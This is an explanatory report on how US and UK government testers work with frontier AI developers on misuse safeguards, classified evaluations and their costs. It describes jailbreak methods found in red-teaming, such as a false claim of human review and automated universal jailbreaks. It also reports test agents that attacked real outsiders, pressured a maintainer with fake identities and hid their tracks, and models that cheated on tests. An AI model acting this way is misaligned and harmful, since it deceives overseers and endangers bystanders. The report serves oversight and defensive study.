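# How governments and frontier AI developers cooperate on security safeguards, and what it costs

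## Who cooperates, on what, and why each side needs the other

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable. Since 2023 they have worked with governments, especially those of the United States and the United Kingdom, to stop people from misusing or stealing these models. Developers let government testers examine unreleased models, and officials share some of what they know about weapons, hackers and spies. Most of this work rests on voluntary agreements rather than law, so either side can narrow or end it.

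### The model's behaviour and the model itself

One of the two things that need securing is the model's behaviour, meaning what it will do for a person who asks. Developers control it with misuse safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check who holds an account and watch for suspicious use. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that flag or block dangerous requests or answers.

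*Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that Anthropic built with the US nuclear security agency to tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. A crude filter on nuclear vocabulary would stop both a user who wants help with a weapon and a student who needs to know how a reactor works, because much of the physics is the same. The classifier sorted conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now runs it on real conversations with its model, Claude.

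Developers also have to secure the model itself. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, stored in ordinary files. Whoever copies those files can run the model on their own machines, without account checks or classifiers, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. For example, an employee could copy the weights and pass them to a foreign intelligence service. Developers guard against this with much the same measures as any holder of valuable secrets. In the White House's voluntary commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists "two-party controls" on its models, which prevent one person from getting access alone.

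A developer has to both protect its model's weights and prevent misuse by customers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its classifiers, and securing the weights doesn't stop a paying customer from getting around the safeguards with a clever prompt. The two jobs also conflict. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers "frequently" give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. This allows better tests of what the model can do, but it also puts the most dangerous version within reach of more people.

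### What each side brings

Governments have the most to offer where the relevant knowledge is secret. A company testing whether its model reveals something important about nuclear bomb design has trouble judging the answers, because the people who could judge them work for the state and may not discuss the subject freely. Anthropic said it went to the nuclear agency because nuclear information is sensitive.

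Intelligence services also know more than companies do about which foreign states are trying to steal what. By 2023, senior US officials, including Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research organisation GovAI. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already briefed the leading AI companies on cybersecurity.

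The government's advantage is less clear when it comes to methods of attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The American and British testers found several jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. One simply added a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. Anthropic credited the governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how). But it also pays members of the public for finding jailbreaks and uses other specialist teams. Government testers therefore seem to be one very good source of jailbreak findings among several, whereas governments have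 no obvious substitute on nuclear weapons. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the partnership well, but its account deserves some trust because it lists weaknesses in the company's own product.

Developers have the models, the engineers who understand them, and the record of how people use them. A government tester can attack the public version of a chatbot like anyone else, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, a copy without safeguards, or the score a classifier gives each attempted attack. Anthropic supplied all of these, along with its internal list of prohibited requests, and found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. The British testers took the same view. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from Anthropic and OpenAI. Usage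 data matter because a classifier that works on invented examples may fail on real conversations, which only the developer has.

Governments want information from the exchange as well as safer products. The British institute says its work is meant to help developers with security and give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. NIST adds a third purpose, understanding the state of international competition in AI. A government that loses access therefore loses knowledge as well as influence, and it can lose access quickly. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of British testing before its release in September 2026. Later tests can still find problems, eWeek noted, but too late for developers to change the safeguards before launch.

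### The government bodies

Five bodies recur in the documented cooperation, four American and one British.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. NIST's page on the centre describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and drafts guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

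The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the British counterpart. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. It also planned a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to work on criminal misuse.

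The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026 it has also played the central role in classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Its AI Security Center works on protecting the models themselves. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president directed several agencies, including the NSA through its AI Security Center, to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

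The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the US nuclear stockpile. It has assessed the risk that Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons, and it worked with the company on the classifier described above.

The Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Its head, Sean Cairncross, has also acquired a role in AI testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage CAISSI jointly.

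In the United States, CAISI formally leads the unclassified tests and the NSA the classified ones, but a developer may have to deal with both and with the White House as well.

### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on July 21, 2023. The first three already contained most of the later programme. Under these, the companies would red-team their models for misuse, work toward sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and invest in protecting unreleased weights. The White House fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Commitments that mentioned particular models covered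 only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies intended all eight commitments to last until regulation dealt with substantially the same issues.

The UK and US governments then set up testing institutes. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute followed from an executive order President Biden had signed on October 30. On August 29, 2024, the US institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, it would work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on safety. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that the agreements did not provide for publishing anything about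 the tests and left out other frontier companies.

In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced on February 14 that the UK institute would be called the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3 that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

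The renaming of the British and American AI institutes seems to have interrupted little of the cooperation on misuse and theft, which were security matters all along. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* treated the new names as a symbolic example of both governments' cooling interest in safety, but it also described joint testing that had continued regardless. OpenAI, for example, worked with UK AISI from May to August 2025, a period that included the American renaming. The subject matter did narrow. The British government said its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and the Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" in US policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security.

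On May 5, 2026, the American centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409) on June 2, 2026. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the classified tests and a voluntary review of advanced models before release. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the decision to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI significant.

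On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading technology executives signed an accord at the White House. The signers included the president of OpenAI, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This accord was also voluntary, and it relied mainly on companies' internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

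CAISI took its present name, CAISSI, that autumn. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November the centre had no permanent director and its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

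### Five kinds of cost

A developer would spend some money on security even with no government involved, because a rival who copies the weights gets the product for free. The 2023 commitments also treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". The cost of cooperation is therefore only the spending that the developer would otherwise have avoided, and company accounts probably don't list that separately.

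One-off costs come from building something new, such as a classifier, a secure room or a redesigned system. For example, after government testers found a jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's detectors, the company restructured its safeguard architecture rather than only patching the flaw. The testers' discovery prompted this work, although the weakness already existed.

Both developers and governments have running costs. A classifier that checks live conversations uses computing power every day that the product is on sale. Anthropic also kept daily channels open with the government testers during critical phases, which took up time its engineers could have spent on other work. Governments pay mainly for testers and the computers they use.

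Delay is the value lost when a model reaches its users later than it could have. EO 14409 allows for government access up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, the organisations that may use a powerful model before the public, mainly to defend important systems. During that time, the developer loses sales and the defenders go without the model. If the developer would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, government access delays the model by less than the full access period, and possibly not at all.

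Lost usefulness falls mostly on customers. Anthropic's cyber safeguards restrict the search for software flaws because attackers need to find them, but so does anyone who wants to fix them. Security professionals can apply to the company for access on some models, and those who are turned away or never apply get a weaker product. Classifier errors also reduce usefulness, but only when innocent conversations are flagged, and an accuracy of 96% does not show how many errors were of that kind and how many were dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

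Exposure, the hardest of the five to quantify, means giving the other side secrets or bargaining power. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the EO 14409 review to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It adds that a federal store of such details could attract attackers. Ropes & Gray advised companies to weigh the implications for intellectual property and competition before taking part, and warned that a voluntary process could become something officials expect of everyone. Governments also expose themselves, since a classifier built on official advice contains some trace of which questions worry weapons experts, and an agency that sees new models only with a company's consent has a reason to avoid offending that company.

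## Government access to models and joint testing of safeguards

Government testers and developers usually work in cycles. They agree on terms, and the developer gives the testers a model and nonpublic material. The testers attack the model's safeguards and report which attacks worked. The developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers attack again. Some cycles begin before a model's release and continue afterward as new attacks appear.

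### The agreement

Testers need permission because they do things that developers forbid customers to do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests for which the company switched off its system for banning abusive accounts, which might otherwise have locked out the testers.

On April 2, 2024, the American and British institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share model access, research findings and staff, according to UK AISI's list of its work. That autumn they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and in December they published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1.

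Each institute also makes its own arrangements with developers. Microsoft announced agreements with both in May 2026. Geo News reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* that Microsoft and American government scientists would develop shared datasets and procedures for testing the company's models, and look for "unexpected behaviours". Microsoft's British partnership covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. Google DeepMind expanded its work with UK AISI in December 2025 through a research memorandum.

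Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the American agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The US government did not disclose the detailed terms, so most of what outsiders learn about testers' access comes from the developers' later accounts.

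### What the developer hands over

Anthropic said it gave CAISI and UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with and without protections, internal documents, and live scores from its classifiers, none of which ordinary users have.

The prototypes were early versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Testers with access to a prototype can find flaws before they affect customers, which gives the developer time to fix them.

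The models ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. Suppose a tester asks the public version about a dangerous pathogen and gets a vague answer. The model may lack the information, or it may have been trained not to give it. An unprotected copy helps testers tell which, because it shows what the model can do without safeguards. Testers can also develop an attack on the unprotected copy first, then adapt it as they add each layer of protection.

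Anthropic's documents covered the design of its safeguards, weaknesses it already knew about, and its detailed rules on which requests to block and how to judge the answers. Testers who have these can go straight to the parts most likely to fail. The rules also give both sides the same definition of a successful attack. Without them, a tester might spend a week extracting information that the company never meant to block.

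A classifier typically scores how dangerous an exchange looks and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. Testers who can see the scores can tell whether their latest change brought a failed attempt closer to succeeding, while outsiders learn only that it failed.

When UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it similar access, including to prototypes, models with some protections removed and the company's internal policy. OpenAI also let the testers read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and turned off individual protections so they could examine the others separately.

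Government testers get so much help that they should succeed sooner than a criminal would. OpenAI noted that malicious users would have a much harder time discovering some of the failures. A result of "six hours to break" therefore probably overstates how easily an outsider could break the safeguard. But a small team with a few weeks can't try everything that thousands of users will try over a year, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a safeguard is sound.

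### Attacks and repairs in 2025

On September 12, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the two institutes.

Anthropic reported that government testers found weaknesses in its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Hidden instructions could mislead early versions of the classifiers, and disguised dangerous requests and answers could get past them. The testers also built software that automatically improves a weak attack, and used it to produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different dangerous requests.

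Anthropic could address most of these findings with patches and better detection, but the jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from its detectors led it to redesign its safeguards. It did so because it treated the attack as one example of a class of weakness that a single patch wouldn't fix. Anthropic hasn't said how much the redesign cost.

CAISI's main finding at OpenAI differed in that the likely victim was the user. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

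CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the software flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. CAISI's team included experts in both software security and jailbreaks. Software security experts alone might have stopped at the first conclusion, and jailbreak experts alone might never have found the software flaws. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

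UK AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and more repetitive. It began in May 2025 and ran through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. Several described configuration faults through which harmful material could enter or leave the product unchecked, a problem that a better classifier would not have solved.

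UK AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of testing. The testers could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only by using sophisticated techniques and after triggering many alerts. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same and closed the account.

Neither company published before-and-after measurements that outsiders could check. NIST, a US government agency, endorsed their accounts and credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

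### How much effort an attack takes now

Retesting is the most important step, because a developer can fix the exact vulnerability that testers reported and leave a similar one open. It is also the easiest step to skip when a release date is near. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder reported that the attack took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

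The results were little better for the next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

Some safeguards have nevertheless improved a great deal. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the better-protected one's safeguards against certain kinds of request. Protection also varies within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against a narrow set of biological requests, and about ten minutes to break its safeguards on other harmful subjects.

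Davies attributed the gains to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to the models' growing ability. If Davies is right, a developer has to build safeguards for each subject and cannot expect the next model to be better protected just because it is more capable. The ten-minute figure would then reflect subjects where the developer has invested less, perhaps with good reason, since a recipe for a biological weapon can do far more damage than most other things a chatbot might produce.

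Hours of expert work are an imperfect measure of safety. An attacker who keeps triggering alarms may lose the account long before the sixth hour, so breaking the safeguards can be harder than the figure suggests. But once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes. Automation may further reduce the work required. In February 2026 UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Comparisons across models are also rough, because the subjects and the testers' access differed too.

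The testing has also widened. In July 2026 UK AISI described attacks on developers' internal monitors, the systems companies use to watch for AI misbehaviour inside their own operations. The same month, the British and American testers published a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its benchmarks gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether the model can turn it into a working attack. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. The two governments were measuring a foreign competitor's abilities, whereas their test cycles with Anthropic and OpenAI were meant to help the developers repair their safeguards.

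### When agents under test attacked outsiders

To find out the full extent of what a model can do, testers remove protections and give it realistic tools. In July 2026, this put people outside the test at risk.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute tested seven models on them in 122 runs. In each run, an AI agent worked on its own over many steps to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. UK AISI gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

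UK AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations on the live internet between July 25 and 28, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of the 43 runs it took part in. That figure is not a reliable rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

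The most serious case involved an agent that tried to get an open-source project to adopt malicious code. The agent created false identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. However, UK AISI admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

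UK AISI had left internet access open in the test environment, so the agents did not break out of it. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for about three days, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the tests.

The misbehaviour had several causes. The agents pursued the task persistently, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear unsolvable within its limits. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders. It acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because earlier that month it had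 reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability tests.

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. That seems unlikely in the British case, because UK AISI has no product to sell and most of the faults it described were its own.

A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Testers therefore can't dismiss an attack as harmless play-acting just because the model's reasoning describes the victims as fictional.

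Other testers have had containment problems. Anthropic reported four incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. UK AISI, by contrast, had chosen to allow the connection in its case. The remedy is much the same for both. UK AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit an agent's permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

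UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It was then able to resume most of its testing, after an interruption of about two months.

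### Which government tests first

During that pause, UK AISI also lost early access to some new models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time UK AISI had not taken part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI.

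The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

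A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The security argument makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and each additional holder of an unreleased copy is another place from which it could leak. But the British had previously taken part in Anthropic's pre-release tests, even though the official suggested that the policy was already in place.

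Putting one government first also means that tests that could run in parallel have to run in sequence. Either the launch waits for both governments, or the second one tests the model after launch. In September, the companies chose to launch without waiting. They gave up advance testing by UK AISI, which had found serious flaws in both companies' safeguards and which Bloomberg, as Stan noted, calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. UK AISI had already paused the most dangerous cyber tests, so the decision had less effect there, but it could still have tested safeguards against biological misuse.

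The American government changed its position within three weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the Trump administration. The reversal allows early access but does not require it. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relayed the Telegraph's report, but neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to requests for comment.

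UK AISI has since tested at least some of the newest models. On December 1 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't arrange, so OpenAI is evidently still giving AISI special access. The results came out after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, however, and don't show that AISI had the model beforehand.

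### What a cycle demands

The most visible demand of government testing is on skilled people's time, although neither company's account includes the hours it took. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, met its testers about once a week for three months, and sorted and answered more than a dozen detailed reports. For comparison, the company's other tests of its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns, equivalent to nearly three people working full time for a year at 1,800 hours each.

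Repairs are harder to budget for, because nobody knows in advance what the testers will find. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day, while one jailbreak led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguards. Neither company gave a cost for any of this work. The companies would have spent many of the hours on testing even without a government partner.

AI agents can solve harder problems when they are allowed to work longer, so a tester who stops one early to save money will underestimate the danger. UK AISI showed in 2026 that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. In separate work with Irregular, it found that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyberattacks. The institute has also released a tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough. This saves some money, but each round of testing still tends to need more computing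 than the last as models become able to work for longer.

The more thorough a test is, the more a developer has to expose. To let testers find the deepest flaws, it has to give them unprotected models, a description of its defences and a list of known weaknesses, which are also what a thief would most want. Since July 2026, it has been clear that testers face risks too. UK AISI had to stop its riskiest work for two months, assign several teams to rebuilding its test environment, notify GitHub and the people its agents had contacted, and arrange an outside review. The incident also burdened the open-source maintainer who rejected the malicious code, and who had not agreed to take part in any test.

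## Classified tests and security clearances

Government testers explained to OpenAI and Anthropic how each attack worked, so the companies could fix the flaws the testers had found. Officials often can't share such details when a test concerns nuclear weapons or the government's own knowledge of hacking. They may classify the test, restricting it to people the government has vetted, or look for a way to turn the secret information into something a company can use.

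### How a test gives secrets away

A weapons laboratory testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear bomb would learn little from questions about basic physics, because textbooks already answer them. Good questions concern the steps where a bomb programme would get stuck, so a list of them reveals what government experts consider hardest. The experts also need the correct answers to mark the model's replies. Even the marks are sensitive. If the model proposes five solutions to a design problem, the marks reveal something the replies alone would not, which is the solution the laboratory considers correct.

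The same applies to hacking. Tech Policy Press noted that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also protects the test itself, because public questions can end up in the text that developers use for training, and a model may then do well or badly for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The top secret setting presumably let testers use secret knowledge in their prompts without sending it to Anthropic's ordinary servers. After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard together.

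The NNSA kept its findings secret but used them to draw up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company's team. A company can use such indicators to know what to look for without learning which answers would be right.

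Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, but neither side could freely share test examples because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore used some example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the classifier had labeled each prompt correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The company described the gap between a security agency and a private company as a harder problem than the technology.

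The classifier's reported accuracy of 96% combines two quite different results. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, so all its errors were misses. The misses made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all queries, so about 73% of the queries (3.8 divided by 5.2) were about weapons. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 weapons queries, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

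Eighty harmless conversations are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 without a mistake. Even a 1% rate would matter in real use, because hardly any users are trying to build a bomb. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of those but, at a 1% false-alarm rate, would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

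Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the artificial test, though someone with a real weapons project would probably disguise their questions more carefully. Anthropic said the classifier worked well in real use but gave no error rates for that use. On this evidence, it is a useful first filter, provided another tool or a person checks what it flags.

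Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association. None of them appears to have announced adopting the classifier or building its own with the NNSA.

The classifier also depends on continued help from the NNSA, since new classified findings may call for new indicators. In early March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order found the government's broad measures against the company illegal. It is unclear whether the stop-work orders affected the classifier. Without the NNSA, Anthropic could have kept running the existing version but could not have checked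 a new one against classified information.

### Secret benchmarks for hacking

Under EO 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, write the classified hacking tests. They must consult White House officials and NIST. The NSA director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials.

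*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies met their 60-day deadline of August 1, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

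On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name the models or say what was wrong with them. If the report is right, the secret assessments already affect what companies release, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions are sound.

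Developers may choose whether to submit a model before release, but they can't opt out of assessment altogether, as Breaking Defense pointed out. The NSA can test any model on sale, much as a customer would. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can't choose whether its model receives the "covered" label.

It is also unclear how much a developer will learn about its own results. Under the order, officials are to share assessments "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase could refer only to deciding which models are covered, but Senator Budd, in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), took it to mean that the director also decides when to share assessments. Under either reading, a developer can't insist on seeing its results, because the order creates no rights enforceable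 against the government in court.

Tech Policy Press expected participating companies to learn their own scores, but thought employees without clearances might not. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, predicted that the process would work as a classified intelligence function rather than as public rulemaking, in which companies can comment on a draft. A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building would be covered, but the answer is much less useful for planning the next model than knowing the threshold would be.

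Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. Another Tech Policy Press article argued that the government could publish the kinds of ability that lead to the label, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. An adversary would learn little from a statement that the tests cover, say, breaking into a network without human help, but could learn more from the actual tasks and the software flaws used in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA both setting the standard and applying it, and proposes outside assessors.

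### Fixing what most engineers may not see

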